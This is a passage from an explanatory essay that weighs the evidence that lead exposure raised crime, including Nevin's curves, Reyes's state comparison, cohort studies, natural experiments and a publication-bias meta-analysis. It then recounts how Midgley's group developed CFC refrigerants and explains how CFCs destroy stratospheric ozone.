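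Confounding is a worry here too, since smokers and poorer people tend to have more lead in their blood. Trials that randomly assign treatment to kidney patients avoid this problem. In one, doctors gave 64 people with chronic kidney disease either a placebo or a drug that binds lead and carries it out in the urine. Two years later, the treated patients' kidneys were filtering slightly more blood than at the start, while the other patients' kidneys had clearly worsened. The trial was small, and the drug may have helped in some other way, but the result is better evidence that ordinary amounts of lead do harm than another survey would be.

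Worldwide, children lose 765 million IQ points a year to lead exposure, and 5.5 million people die of cardiovascular disease caused by it, according to an estimate in Environmental Health News' *Lead exposure still stunts cognitive development in children worldwide*. Heart disease and stroke kill roughly 20 million people a year, so lead would account for more than a quarter of those deaths. That share can be right only if most of the association between lead and cardiovascular death in studies like Menke's is causal.

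Both global figures count lead from all sources. Cars no longer add lead, but some of the lead from gasoline is still in city soil. Much of today's exposure comes from poorly regulated industry in developing countries, especially the recycling of lead batteries.

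## Did leaded gasoline raise crime?

If lead left a generation of children a little less able to learn and control themselves, some of them may have broken the law more often as adults. American crime rose from 1960 to about 1990 and then, contrary to forecasts, fell steeply in every region (Hall 2013). The use of lead in gasoline had risen and fallen about two decades earlier. According to the lead-crime hypothesis, the lead caused much of the crime. The American journalist Kevin Drum made the idea famous in 2013, and Brookings' *New evidence that lead exposure increases crime* later said the case for it had become "much stronger".

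The hypothesis is that lead damages young children's brains, which affects their behavior in childhood and leads to offending in adulthood. The last step is plausible enough. *Environmental Policy as Social Policy?* (Reyes, 2007) cites a study of 678 thirteen-year-olds in which 58% of those with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had become delinquent, compared with 10% of the rest.

Researchers disagree about how lead exposure might increase crime. *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro) describes three possibilities. Lead might make people more aggressive, which would mainly increase violence. It might make them fail at school, so that they have less to lose by stealing. Or it might weaken their self-control, which could increase both violence and theft. In principle, the types of crime that follow lead exposure should show which explanation is right, but studies contradict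 one another about which types those are.

### Nevin's national curves

In 2000 the economic consultant Rick Nevin found that lead levels in American children's surroundings closely matched the crime rate 23 years later, when those children were young adults. Gould reports that, by Nevin's calculation, gasoline lead between 1941 and 1986 explained nearly 90% of the variation in violent crime between 1960 and 1998.

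"Explained" has only a statistical meaning here, and a figure of 90% is easier to reach than it sounds. Any two quantities that rise in straight lines have a correlation of 1. Two curves that rise and then fall will also match well if the researcher can shift one in time until the peaks line up. Nevin had 39 years of crime figures, but each year's figure was close to the one before, so he was in effect comparing one rise and one fall. Anything that peaked at about the same time as gasoline lead would have fitted nearly as well.

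In *Understanding International Crime Trends*, Nevin extended the comparison to nine countries and again found close matches, with best-fitting lags from 18 years for burglary to 23 for robbery. A coincidence is less likely across several countries, especially if they removed lead at different times. But choosing the best lag for each crime improves the match whether or not lead is the cause, and Nevin could control for little besides unemployment. The pattern is also less uniform than his curves suggest. Higney and his co-authors point out that homicide fell in both Europe and the United States, while total crime fell only in the United States.

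McCall and Land devised a sharper test in 2004. If lead raises crime by harming children, it should do so only among people born in the high-lead years, not among older people alive at the same time. They compared murder rates from 1960 to 1995 in 11 groups defined by year of birth and found no relationship with childhood lead. Hall thinks 11 groups were probably too few to detect an effect reliably. In 2016 Lauritsen, Rezey and Heimer found that past lead levels tracked the violent crime recorded by police but not the violent crime that victims reported in a national survey. They considered the survey the better measure, so part of the match Nevin found may come from changes in how the police recorded crime.

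Other researchers have compared places instead of years. In a study of six American cities, Mielke and Zahran attributed 66 to 89% of the variation in aggravated assault to earlier levels of lead in the air. Taylor, Forbes and colleagues found a similar link in Australian suburbs and states in *The relationship between atmospheric lead emissions and aggressive crime* (2016). These studies risk the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of places is true of the people in them. Neighborhoods beside freeways had more lead and more crime, but the people committing the crimes may not have been the ones who absorbed the most lead.

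### Reyes's comparison of states

Reyes, an economist at Amherst College, used the fact that lead levels in gasoline fell at different rates in different states. In 1975 a gallon of regular leaded gasoline contained 1.85 grams of lead in Nebraska and 2.30 in Mississippi. Such differences came from pipeline routes, the age of cars and drivers' preference for premium fuel, none of which has an obvious connection with crime. She checked whether lead in gasoline predicted lead in people's blood, and found that each extra gram per gallon was associated with an extra 3.3 µg/dL.

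She then compared violent crime in each state from 1985 to 2002 with the lead its offenders would have been exposed to as children, adjusting for unemployment, police numbers, imprisonment and abortion. This improves on Nevin's work because a nationwide change, such as a recession, affects all the states at once and so can't explain why crime fell further in some than in others.

Reyes estimated that 10% less childhood lead exposure went with about 8% less violent crime two decades later, an elasticity of 0.8. She found little effect on property crime, and her result for murder depended on leaving out places such as New York and Washington, DC.

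From this she calculated that the removal of lead had cut violent crime by 56% between 1992 and 2002. That number is the size of the decline that lead alone should have produced, though readers often mistake it for lead's share of the decline. Violent crime actually fell by 34%. Reyes also credited legal abortion with a 29% decline. Together the two would have cut violent crime by 69%, about twice the real fall. She suggested that other forces had pushed crime up in the same years. That is possible, but the gap would also appear if her estimate were too high.

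### Following individual children

Studies that follow individuals avoid the ecological fallacy. In the best known, researchers recruited pregnant women between 1979 and 1984 from four clinics in poor parts of Cincinnati, where lead poisoning was common. They measured the children's blood lead repeatedly until age six and a half. When 250 of the children were 19 to 24 years old, the researchers searched county records and found that 54% had been arrested, about 800 times in all.

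Bellinger calls this the strongest epidemiological evidence for the hypothesis and gives the results as rate ratios. A ratio of 1.4 means that people with 5 µg/dL more lead had 40% more arrests, after adjustment for sex, social class and the mother's IQ and education.

| When blood lead was measured | All arrests | Arrests for violence |
|---|---|---|
| In pregnancy | 1.4 (1.07 to 1.85) | No clear effect |
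| Average over early childhood | No clear effect | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) |
| At age six | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) | 1.5 (1.1 to 1.9) |

The University of Cincinnati's *Childhood Lead Exposure Associated With Criminal Behavior in Adulthood* (2008) reported "the first evidence of a direct link", but which lead measurement matters depends on the type of arrest, and several of the intervals only just exclude no effect. In a further analysis, reported in *Age of Greatest Susceptibility to Childhood Lead Exposure*, children whose lead levels stayed high until age five or six had more arrests than others with the same average. The Cincinnati data do not support Nevin's interpretation of his lags as a sign of damage in the first year of life.

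The researchers later followed the group to age 33. By 2013, according to *Pediatric Exposures to Neurotoxicants*, 78% had been arrested at least once. Talayero, Robbins and colleagues (2023), in *The association between lead exposure and crime*, report that lead in pregnancy still predicted adult arrests, but average childhood lead predicted neither arrests in general nor arrests for violence. Their review covers several other groups of children:

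| Place | People | Lead measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, New Zealand | 871 | Baby teeth | More convictions among those with more lead |
| Dunedin, New Zealand | 553 | Blood at age 11 | Odds of conviction 1.23 times as high (1.00 to 1.51); for violence, 1.13 (0.82 to 1.55) |
| Chicago | 212 | Blood before age 6 | More antisocial behavior, but no more arrests |
| Milwaukee | 89,129 | Highest blood level before age 6 | 2.5 times the risk of committing gun violence at 5 to 10 µg/dL; 3.5 times at 20 or more |

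In Christchurch, lead explained less than 1% of the differences in offending between people. Fergusson, who led that study, argued that such a weak link could not account for the huge percentages in Nevin's work, and Hall calls this gap the main anomaly in the evidence. Part of the gap arises because the two percentages measure different things. If every child in a city absorbed the same extra amount of lead, lead would explain none of the differences in offending between them, even if it had made all of them more likely to offend.

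Reyes reports that the average blood lead of American children under six fell from 18 µg/dL in 1976 to 2.8 in 1991, a drop of about three steps of 5 µg/dL. At the Cincinnati rate ratio of 1.3 per step, arrests for violence would fall by about 55%, which is close to Reyes's own estimate. But the interval around that ratio is consistent with anything from no fall to a fall of about three-quarters, and 250 people from the poorest parts of one city do not represent the whole country well.

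### Four natural experiments

Family poverty is still the obvious alternative explanation for these results, so economists have looked for differences in lead exposure that families did not choose. An online appendix to *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis* (2022) summarizes the main attempts.

Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling followed about 800,000 Swedish children and estimated their blood lead from the lead in local moss. Moss has no roots and takes up what settles on it from the air, so its lead content reflects how much lead was falling on a neighborhood in a given year. The researchers then compared children born in different places and years. The results were mixed but tended to show a small increase in crime with more lead. This study is by far the largest of the four and the best able to detect a small effect.

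In Rhode Island, Aizer and Currie linked the blood tests of 124,579 children to detention and prison records. They compared children who lived near busy roads with others born in different years, as lead was being removed from gasoline. They also compared siblings. In a simple comparison, each extra 1 µg/dL raised the chance of being locked up by 0.14 percentage points. Talayero and her co-authors also cite a much larger figure from a fuller model, 1.3 points on a base of 1.8%. As in the IQ research, random error in blood tests may explain some of the difference. But the larger figure cannot hold across the range of exposure in the 1970s, because at 15 µg/dL it would have raised the share of children in detention by nearly 20 percentage points.

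Billings and Schnepel studied the removal of lead from children's homes in Charlotte, North Carolina. A child qualified for help after two blood tests showed lead above 10 µg/dL. The researchers compared children who qualified with others whose first test was above that threshold and whose second was just below it. Blood tests vary enough for chance to decide many such cases, so this is close to a randomized trial. The children who got help went on to commit fewer crimes, and the difference was larger for property crime than for violent crime. However, the help also included medical and nutritional advice, so lower lead may not explain the whole difference.

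Feigenbaum and Muller studied a period before leaded gasoline could have affected adults. Many American cities built their water systems around 1900, and those close to a lead refinery were more likely to choose lead pipes. They used each city's distance to the nearest refinery in 1899 to predict whether it had lead pipes, then compared homicide rates between 1921 and 1936. In one version of the analysis, according to the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, the homicide rate was more than twice as high in the exposed cities. Cities near refineries may have differed in other ways, such as having more heavy industry. But the study does not rely on the curves that Nevin and Reyes used, so the coincidences that might have misled them cannot explain its result.

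All four studies found that lead raised crime, across different countries, periods and sources of lead. They are good evidence of a causal effect, but their estimates of its size differ.

### Detecting publication bias

Higney and his co-authors gathered 542 estimates of lead's effect on crime from 24 studies and found that the published research exaggerates the effect. They looked for publication bias by comparing precise estimates with imprecise ones. Without this bias, a chart of estimates against precision should look like a symmetrical funnel, with precise estimates clustered near the true effect and imprecise ones scattered on both sides. If researchers don't publish imprecise results that show no effect, one side of the funnel will be thin and the average of the published estimates will be too high.

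One way to correct for this is to fit a line:

estimate = true effect + *b* × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. Bias makes imprecise estimates larger, so *b* is positive when there is bias and should be close to zero otherwise. The line's value at a standard error of zero is the predicted effect for a perfectly precise study. For example, if small studies have a standard error of 0.10 and report an average effect of 0.25, while large studies have a standard error of 0.02 and report 0.09, then *b* is (0.25 − 0.09) ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = 2, and the corrected effect is 0.09 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.05.

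When the team used one main estimate from each of the 24 studies, *b* was 3.7 and the corrected effect was almost exactly zero. Another method, trim and fill, estimates how many results are missing from the thin side of the funnel and adds them. It added 226 to the original 542.

These corrections can go too far, because small studies may find larger effects for real reasons, such as a focus on heavily polluted neighborhoods. The team therefore also adjusted for features such as the country, the type of crime and whether a study looked at people or places. Nobody knows the right set of adjustments, so the researchers tried every combination, more than half a million for the full set of estimates, and averaged the results. In his doctoral thesis, *Life Unleaded*, Higney (2023) reports a final elasticity of 0.09, about a ninth of the figure Reyes found for violent crime.

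### Lead's share of the fall in homicide

The thesis estimates that falling lead explains 7 to 28% of the decline in American homicide. The team's published inputs are enough to rework this. The typical blood lead of American children fell by 88% between 1976 and 2009, and the homicide rate fell by 54% between 1989 and 2014. With an elasticity of 0.09:

fall in homicide due to lead = 0.09 × 88% = 7.9%

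share of the decline = 7.9 ÷ 54 = 15%

| Elasticity | Fall in homicide due to lead | Share of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3.5% | 7% |
| 0.09 | 7.9% | 15% |
| 0.17 | 15% | 28% |
| 0.8 (Reyes, for all violent crime) | 70% | 130% |

About 21,500 Americans were murdered in 1989, so a fall of 7.9% is about 1,700 fewer deaths a year.

The dates do not quite match, since a child tested in 2009 was still a child in 2014, but this hardly matters because most of the drop in blood lead came before 1991. The arithmetic is a bigger problem, because multiplying an elasticity by a percentage change is accurate only for small changes, and 88% is a large one. If each successive 1% cut in lead lowers homicide by 0.09% of what remains, the total fall is 1 − 0.12^0.09, or 17%, and lead's share of the decline rises to about 32%. The same elasticity can give a share of either 15% or 32%, depending on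 how the effect of lead tapers off at low levels, which nobody has measured for crime.

### The earlier draft and the replies

Higney, Moro and Hanley (2021) first circulated the meta-analysis as a University of Glasgow working paper under the same title, and that version was less favorable to the hypothesis. Its abstract, which the economist Tyler Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does reducing lead exposure limit crime?* (2022), put lead's share of the fall in homicide at 0 to 36%. In the strongest studies, the effect was close to zero. UnHerd (2021) wrote that the link now "looks a lot smaller than it did".

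Drum replied on his blog, Jabberwocking, that if lead does raise crime, few studies should find a negative effect, so their absence need not mean that anyone hid them. A real effect would indeed move the whole funnel to one side, but it wouldn't make imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, which is the pattern the team found. Drum also argued there that lead-crime studies take too long for researchers to discard a dull result, and that no industry gains from suppressing one. It is reasonable to expect less bias than in drug trials for those reasons. However, hardly anyone believes that lead prevents crime, so a researcher who got that answer might well assume it was a mistake and not write it up.

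A better reason to doubt the near-zero result is the scale on which the team measured it. To combine very different studies, they converted each estimate to a partial correlation:

partial correlation = *t* ÷ √(*t*² + degrees of freedom)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the number of observations. A *t* of 10 is overwhelming evidence of some effect, but it gives a partial correlation of about 0.85 in a study of about 40 yearly crime figures and 0.01 in a study of 800,000 people. In a January 2022 draft, Higney and colleagues reported an average of 0.01 for the seven studies with natural experiments or similar designs. Some of those studies are very large, so an average that small is compatible with an effect large enough to matter. Higney and colleagues warn in the draft that partial correlations do not measure the size of an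 effect in practical terms.

The appendix of August 2022 converts the estimated effects into shares of the homicide decline, and gets 0 to 5% from the strongest studies and 6 to 52% from all of them. The conversion uses the year-to-year standard deviation of the national homicide rate, which is about a quarter of the average rate. But for an event that happens to 1.8% of people, like detention in Rhode Island, the standard deviation across individuals is more than seven times the average. Using the national figure for studies of individuals could therefore understate the effect more than twentyfold. The final range of 7 to 28% is a better guide than 0 to 5%, though it draws on weaker studies as well as strong ones.

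### Reviews since 2023

Talayero and her co-authors excluded all studies of areas and found 17 papers on individuals. They could not pool the results as planned because only two studies measured lead and crime in comparable ways. They concluded that exposure in the womb or early childhood raises the risk of criminal behavior, but that the "striking results" of the area studies do not carry over to individuals.

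Shaffer, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Lead Exposure and Antisocial Behavior*, judged that lead is a likely cause of antisocial behavior. Their review, published in *Environment International*, covered 43 studies of people and 37 of animals. Animal studies can't measure crime, but they rule out poverty as an explanation for their results because experimenters choose which animals get lead. The team rated the evidence as moderate for conduct disorders and for breaking social norms, the category closest to crime, but only slight for aggression in both people and animals. If they are right, lead is more likely to increase crime through poor self-control or failure at school than by making people violent.

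The question has begun to affect policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency may add reduced antisocial behavior to the benefits it weighs against the cost of lead rules. *Environmental Exposure* (2026), a policy brief from the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures, reports no new study of lead but recommends testing whether better air filters in homes, schools and prisons would reduce crime.

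### Cause and share of blame

On balance, cohort studies and natural experiments suggest that lead causes crime, in the sense that some people who offended would not have done so with less lead in their blood. Lead's share of the American crime decline also depends on how far exposure fell and what else changed at the time. In a country where children's exposure to lead never changed, lead could do the same harm to each child but would explain none of the change in crime.

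The shares of different causes need not add up to 100%. Suppose a young man shoots someone in a quarrel over drug territory, and he would have walked away if lead had not made him impulsive. Without the drug market, there would have been no quarrel. Removing either cause would have prevented the killing, so each accounts for all of it. Researchers have also estimated the shares of the decline in crime due to police numbers, prison sentences, the end of the crack epidemic and legal abortion, usually one at a time.

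Homicide can also change quickly for reasons other than lead. American murders rose by nearly 30% in 2020, when most people of the usual age for violence had grown up after the phaseout. That increase shows that other causes could explain much of the earlier rise and fall, though it is not evidence against a causal effect of lead.

The homicide calculation included blood lead from every source, so leaded gasoline alone explains less of the decline than lead as a whole. By Reyes's figures, gasoline produced about 80% of American lead emissions in 1975. If it accounted for the same proportion of the fall in children's blood lead, its removal explains about 12% of the decline in homicide, with a range of roughly 6 to 22%.

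## How the search for a safe refrigerant found CFCs

General Motors bought the refrigerator maker Frigidaire around the end of the First World War. The business lost $2.5 million in 1921, when it built only 365 machines, according to Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010). Sales improved later in the decade, but refrigerators across the industry contained poisonous refrigerants, and their pipes sometimes leaked. Frigidaire used sulfur dioxide, and other makers used ammonia or methyl chloride.

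### Deaths from leaking refrigerators

Sulfur dioxide and ammonia at least smell strongly enough to drive people out of a room, but methyl chloride smells so faint that a family could sleep through a leak. Cincinnati Magazine's *Refrigeration Was A Wonderful Invention When It Wasn’t Trying To Kill You* recounts that a Cincinnati dealer advertised the gas in 1923 as "harmless, odorless and non-poisonous". After methyl chloride reportedly asphyxiated two people in Danbury, Connecticut, manufacturers insisted that it was wholly safe, citing laboratory experiments and 25 years of use in the French Navy. Time magazine, which reported their defense, added that the leak might not have been the only cause of the deaths.

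Chicago had a worse run of deaths in the summer of 1929. On 17 July, methyl chloride fumes killed three members of one family in their apartment. A news report of that day, Papers Past's *Deaths from Fumes*, said people blamed similar leaks for about 20 other deaths during the heat wave. Doctors knew little about the gas. Kegel, McNally and Pope (1929), in *Methyl Chloride Poisoning from Domestic Refrigerators*, wrote that textbooks on poisons either mentioned it briefly or left out its toxic effects.

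On 15 May 1929, burning X-ray film in the basement of the Cleveland Clinic gave off poisonous gas that killed most of the 123 victims. Popular histories cite this disaster more often than any other, although it had nothing to do with refrigerators. Invention & Technology and EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Midgley Introduces Dichlorodifluoromethane as a Refrigerant Gas* both blame a methyl chloride leak.

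General Motors began looking for a safer refrigerant in 1928, so neither Cleveland nor Chicago can have prompted the search. Hamilton (1963) writes in *The Organic Fluorochemicals Industry* that fatal leaks in crowded places such as hospitals and theaters had alarmed the public by then. The Chicago deaths do help explain why the industry adopted the new refrigerant so quickly.

### What the new refrigerant had to do

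According to Invention & Technology, Kettering needed a whole Saturday afternoon to interest Midgley, who was then working on synthetic rubber. Midgley began the search in the autumn of 1928 at Ohio State University with two chemists, Albert Henne and Robert McNary. EBSCO's date of early 1930 for the assignment seems too late, because the three men applied for a patent on a manufacturing process on 5 April 1930. That would leave barely three months for the search, the animal tests and the design of the process.

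The researchers had a written specification. In his radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime*, Kettering said that the gas must not burn, poison people or irritate them, and should not be expensive. It also had to boil at a suitable temperature. A refrigerant that boils at too high a temperature will not evaporate in a cold cabinet unless the machine keeps it under a partial vacuum, which draws in air through any leak. One that boils at too low a temperature, such as carbon dioxide, needs very high pressure to turn it back into liquid. Carbon dioxide was otherwise so much safer than its rivals that the US Navy allowed no other refrigerant on its ships, but the equipment was bulky and leaked easily.

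Sulfur dioxide boils at about −10°C, methyl chloride at −24°C and ammonia at −33°C, so a replacement in similar machines had to boil between about 0 and −40°C. EBSCO gives the preferred boiling range as about −1 to 4°C, but this must be wrong, because the same entry treats −15°C as acceptable.

### Why the group chose fluorine

Midgley went back to the periodic table, which had helped him find tetraethyl lead. The known refrigerants were all compounds of a few elements: hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulfur and the halogens, the column that contains fluorine, chlorine and bromine. The group marked on the table how flammable and how poisonous the compounds of each element tended to be. Flammability fell from left to right, and toxicity fell from bottom to top. The safest place on both counts was therefore the top right, where fluorine is. (The column to the right of it contains gases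 such as neon, which hardly form compounds at all.)

Fluorine was a surprising answer because sodium fluoride was an insecticide, hydrofluoric acid dissolves glass, and chemists had published many alarming reports about compounds of carbon and fluorine. According to Hamilton, the group guessed correctly that the chemists' samples had contained poisonous impurities. Carbon holds fluorine very tightly, so a pure compound might be too unreactive to do any harm.

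EBSCO gives a less orderly account, in which a mistake in a reference book first drew the chemists' attention to fluorine. The book listed the boiling point of carbon tetrafluoride as −15°C instead of about −128°C. The mistake is plausible, since chemists had isolated the compound only in 1926. Both accounts could be true, because the lucky mistake could have suggested fluorine and the table could then have given the group a reason to persist. Midgley joked that plotting boiling points was the scientist's substitute for "tea leaves and crystal balls".

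Carbon tetrafluoride was useless as a household refrigerant, but replacing some of its fluorine with chlorine raises the boiling point in large, regular steps:

| Compound | Chlorine atoms | Fluorine atoms | Boiling point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tetrachloride | 4 | 0 | 77°C |
| CFC-11 | 3 | 1 | 24°C |
| CFC-12 | 2 | 2 | −30°C |
| CFC-13 | 1 | 3 | −81°C |
| Carbon tetrafluoride | 0 | 4 | −128°C |

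Only CFC-12 has a pressure in the right range. At room temperature in a closed vessel, its pressure is about 70 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, while carbon dioxide's is more than 800 above.

### Swarts's recipe and the pure bottle

CFC-12 was not a new substance. The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had worked out how to make such compounds around 1890, according to the German trade journal Die Kälte's *Siebzig Jahre Sicherheit, Teil 2*. ChemEd X's *Chemist Frederic Swarts* credits him with the first preparation of CFC-12 itself and counts him among only about half a dozen fluorine chemists in the world at the time. Nobody had found a use for it. Midgley's group followed his method, which swaps chlorine for fluorine by heating carbon tetrachloride, a dry-cleaning fluid, with antimony trifluoride:

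3 CCl₄ + 2 SbF₃ → 3 CCl₂F₂ + 2 SbCl₃

The chemists made a few grams of the gas and put it in a closed chamber with a guinea pig, which breathed normally and seemed well. A second batch killed another guinea pig almost at once.

The cause was contaminated antimony trifluoride. Midgley had bought several bottles, probably the whole American supply, and only one was pure and dry, according to the reference publisher Salem Press. Water in the others made the reaction produce phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War. The group happened to open the pure bottle first. Accounts of the number of bottles or batches vary, but the chance of starting with the good one was between one in three and one in five.

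Kettering thought Midgley had "almost missed" the discovery. A dead guinea pig would have seemed to confirm what everyone expected from fluorine. But if Hamilton is right that the group already suspected impurities in other chemists' samples, it might have purified the gas and tried again. Swarts's recipe was also in print and the industry badly wanted a better refrigerant, so someone else might well have found CFC-12 a few years later.

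The poison was simple to remove. *Manufacture of aliphatic fluoro compounds*, a patent by Midgley, Henne and McNary, describes a process in which the gas rises from the reaction chamber into a cooled section. Molecules with too little fluorine condense there and run back to react again, while CFC-12 passes through two washes of caustic soda and a drying bath of sulfuric acid. According to Kettering, in the last stage of the animal tests the chemists replaced all the nitrogen in the air with CFC-12 without harming the animals.

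### The candle demonstration

Midgley announced the refrigerant in April 1930 at an American Chemical Society meeting in Atlanta. He filled his lungs with the vapor and breathed it out softly over a lit candle, which went out. He and Henne published their results that year as "Organic Fluorides as Refrigerants". Some later accounts contain errors. EBSCO dates the demonstration to 1937, and Invention & Technology says Midgley boiled the liquid over a burner, but the liquid boils at −30°C and would not have needed one.

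Midgley's candle demonstration was much better evidence than the one he gave reporters with tetraethyl lead in 1924, because it resembled the real hazard. A refrigerator leak usually exposes people to a lot of gas for a short time, as the demonstration did. Midgley also had results from animal tests. DuPont did extensive toxicity tests, and the US Bureau of Mines published a study of the gas in 1930. CFC-12 can still suffocate people if it displaces enough of the air in a room, but a leak from a kitchen refrigerator was no longer likely to kill anyone.

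### Air conditioners, spray cans and foams

General Motors and DuPont formed Kinetic Chemicals in 1930 to make the gas, and built its plant at Deepwater, where ten men had died making tetraethyl lead. Kinetic sold the gas to Frigidaire and to competing refrigerator makers. Within five years, the companies using it had sold more than eight million refrigerators. By 1932 Kinetic was also selling CFC-11, which suited the large machines that cool theaters and offices. Air conditioning spread to houses and cars after the Second World War and helped draw Americans to the hot southern states.

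Kettering called the next use of CFCs, as a propellant for sprays, "unforeseen". American soldiers in malarial areas needed an easy way to spray insecticide, and the researchers Goodhue and Sullivan showed that CFC-12 could drive it out of a small container as a fine mist. Manufacturers packed more than 40 million of these containers for the armed forces. The containers were heavy and costly because they had to withstand the pressure of pure CFC-12. In 1947 manufacturers brought out a low-pressure valve and began mixing in CFCs that boil at higher temperatures, which let them use light cans like those for beer. Hair spray and shaving cream soon outsold insecticide.

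Makers of plastic foam also turned to CFCs. They had been producing the bubbles in polyurethane with carbon dioxide, made by adding water to one of the ingredients. CFC-11 was cheaper and stayed in the bubbles, where it slowed the passage of heat, making the foam a better insulator. Other users cleaned electronic circuits, sterilized medical instruments and froze food with CFCs, according to *A historical look at chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants*.

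| Year | Production of CFC-12 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 545 tons | Lawrence Hall of Science |
| 1945 | 20,000 tons | Lawrence Hall of Science |
| 1960 | About 98,000 metric tons | Hamilton |
| 1974 (peak) | 473,000 tons | EBSCO |

The first two figures come from the Lawrence Hall of Science's *CFCs Are Invented*. They may cover only DuPont's output, but hardly anyone else was making CFCs then.

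The new uses also released the gas into the air sooner. A refrigerator is meant to keep its refrigerant for years, while a spray can releases all of its propellant within weeks or months of purchase. By 1960, spray cans accounted for about half of American fluorocarbon sales and cooling for about 40%.

### The two searches compared

Both were narrow-objective searches, but their lists of wanted properties were very different.

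| | Antiknock additive | Refrigerant |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted properties | Stops knock in small amounts, dissolves in fuel, keeps in storage, costs little | Boils at the right temperature, does not burn, poison or irritate, costs little |
| Properties tested | Antiknock strength, cost, solubility, stability, effects on plugs and valves | Boiling point, flammability, toxicity to animals and other physical properties |
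| Properties never tested in the search | How much lead left the exhaust, where it settled, what small amounts did to people over years | Where leaked gas went, how long it lasted, what it did when it finally broke down |
| How quickly the omission could have shown itself | Lead in garage dust: by 1925, within three years of the first sales. Subtle harm to children: probably not before the late 1960s | CFC-12 in the air: by 1951, about 20 years after the first sales. Damage to ozone: not before the 1970s |

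The 1951 date comes from spectra of sunlight that scientists recorded on long rolls of paper at Jungfraujoch, a research station in the Swiss Alps. They were studying the sun, but gases in the air absorb particular wavelengths, so the rolls also recorded the atmosphere. *First measurements of CFC-12 in 1951 at Jungfraujoch* (Makkor, Palm and colleagues, 2026) reports finding CFC-12 in scans of the 1951 rolls, which were recorded about 19 years before the British scientist James Lovelock made the first direct measurements.

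They estimated its concentration at about 26 molecules per trillion molecules of air, nearly three times what models had predicted, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Ozone-depleting chemicals detected by scientists in the atmosphere in 1951*. The true level was probably lower, because that concentration throughout the atmosphere would require about 550,000 metric tons, more than 25 years of production at the 1945 rate. The models' figure is also within the measurement's margin of error.

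The search for a refrigerant did consider human safety. Midgley's group tested CFC-12 on animals before anyone sold it. By contrast, he had admitted in 1922 that the company had no experimental data on the public risk from leaded gasoline. A serious rule against poisons would probably have ruled out tetraethyl lead, but it favored CFC-12, and stricter tests of the same kind would have favored it even more. The animals had breathed air that was nearly four-fifths CFC-12, about 30 billion times its estimated atmospheric concentration in 1951. No inhalation test could have revealed the harm, because CFCs hurt people by thinning the ozone layer.

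The group could not have foreseen the harm from experience with older refrigerants. Each safety requirement on its list addressed a fault that those gases had shown in people's homes. Ammonia and sulfur dioxide are reactive and dissolve in water, so they are dangerous to breathe but usually leave the air within days or weeks. Refrigerator makers had therefore never needed to ask what happened to leaked gas once it was outdoors. The group solved the safety problem in the home by choosing a gas that reacted with almost nothing, but this also meant that the processes that had cleared earlier leaks from the air would not clear the new gas.

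A chemist in 1930 could have worked out that such a gas would build up in the atmosphere, but had little reason to worry about it. If the whole output of 1931 had mixed evenly through the atmosphere, it would have made up about one molecule in 40 trillion. The question was worth reconsidering in the late 1940s, when annual production was dozens of times larger and manufacturers were starting to put the gas into cans designed to release it.

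## How an inert gas destroys ozone

In his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, the American chemist Sherwood Rowland (1995) lists three ways most gases released at ground level leave the air. Colored gases, such as chlorine, absorb visible sunlight and break apart. Rain removes gases that dissolve easily, such as hydrogen chloride. Almost all compounds with hydrogen attached to carbon react with the hydroxyl radical (OH), a very reactive fragment of a water molecule. OH pulls a hydrogen atom off the compound and so begins to oxidize the rest.

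CFC-12 is colorless, so visible sunlight doesn't break it down, and it hardly dissolves in water, so rain doesn't wash it out of the air. It also has no hydrogen atoms for hydroxyl radicals to remove, and carbon holds chlorine too tightly for hydroxyl to pull off a chlorine atom at any temperature in the atmosphere. Methyl chloride, one of the poisonous refrigerants that CFC-12 replaced, has three hydrogen atoms and an atmospheric lifetime of about 11 months, while NOAA puts the lifetime of CFC-12 at 102 years. CFC-12 was safe to breathe in a kitchen because it is inert, and it accumulated in the atmosphere for the same reason.

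Short-wave ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart. CFC-11 absorbs wavelengths below about 220 nanometers (billionths of a meter), but oxygen and ozone high in the atmosphere absorb everything below 290 nanometers before it reaches the lower air. A CFC molecule therefore has to drift up to 25 or 30 km, above most of the ozone. Some of the light that breaks CFCs apart reaches that height because its wavelengths fall between those that oxygen absorbs most strongly and those that ozone absorbs most strongly. A CFC-11 molecule would last about 40 days at 30 km, and about 100 times as long at 20 km. CFC-12 absorbs this light less well and breaks down about a tenth as fast. More than 98% of the atmosphere is below 30 km, so the light reaches very little of the CFC gas at any moment, and the average molecule survives for decades.

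### The ozone reactions

In 1930, the year Midgley announced his refrigerant, the British scientist Sydney Chapman explained the ozone layer with four reactions:

O₂ + light → O + O

O + O₂ → O₃

O₃ + light → O₂ + O

O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂

Light splits ozone molecules but destroys hardly any ozone overall, because the loose oxygen atom usually joins an oxygen molecule to form ozone again. Ozone disappears for good only when a loose atom reacts with an ozone molecule to form ordinary oxygen. That reaction is too slow to explain why the stratosphere has as little ozone as it does. In the early 1970s Paul Crutzen and Harold Johnston proposed that natural traces of nitrogen oxides speed up the loss.

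Chlorine speeds it up in the same way. Light frees a chlorine atom from the CFC molecule:

CCl₂F₂ + light → CClF₂ + Cl

The remaining fragment reacts with oxygen and usually releases another chlorine atom. Each atom then goes through a cycle of two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding these reactions together gives O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂, which is Chapman's slow reaction. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so it is a catalyst. According to Rowland, one chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. An ozone molecule weighs about 1.35 times as much as a chlorine atom, so a gram of chlorine can destroy about 135 kilograms of ozone. Sunlight keeps making more ozone, so the ozone layer thins but doesn't vanish.

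Two side reactions pause the cycle by locking chlorine into compounds that do not attack ozone:

Cl + CH₄ → HCl + CH₃

ClO + NO₂ → ClONO₂

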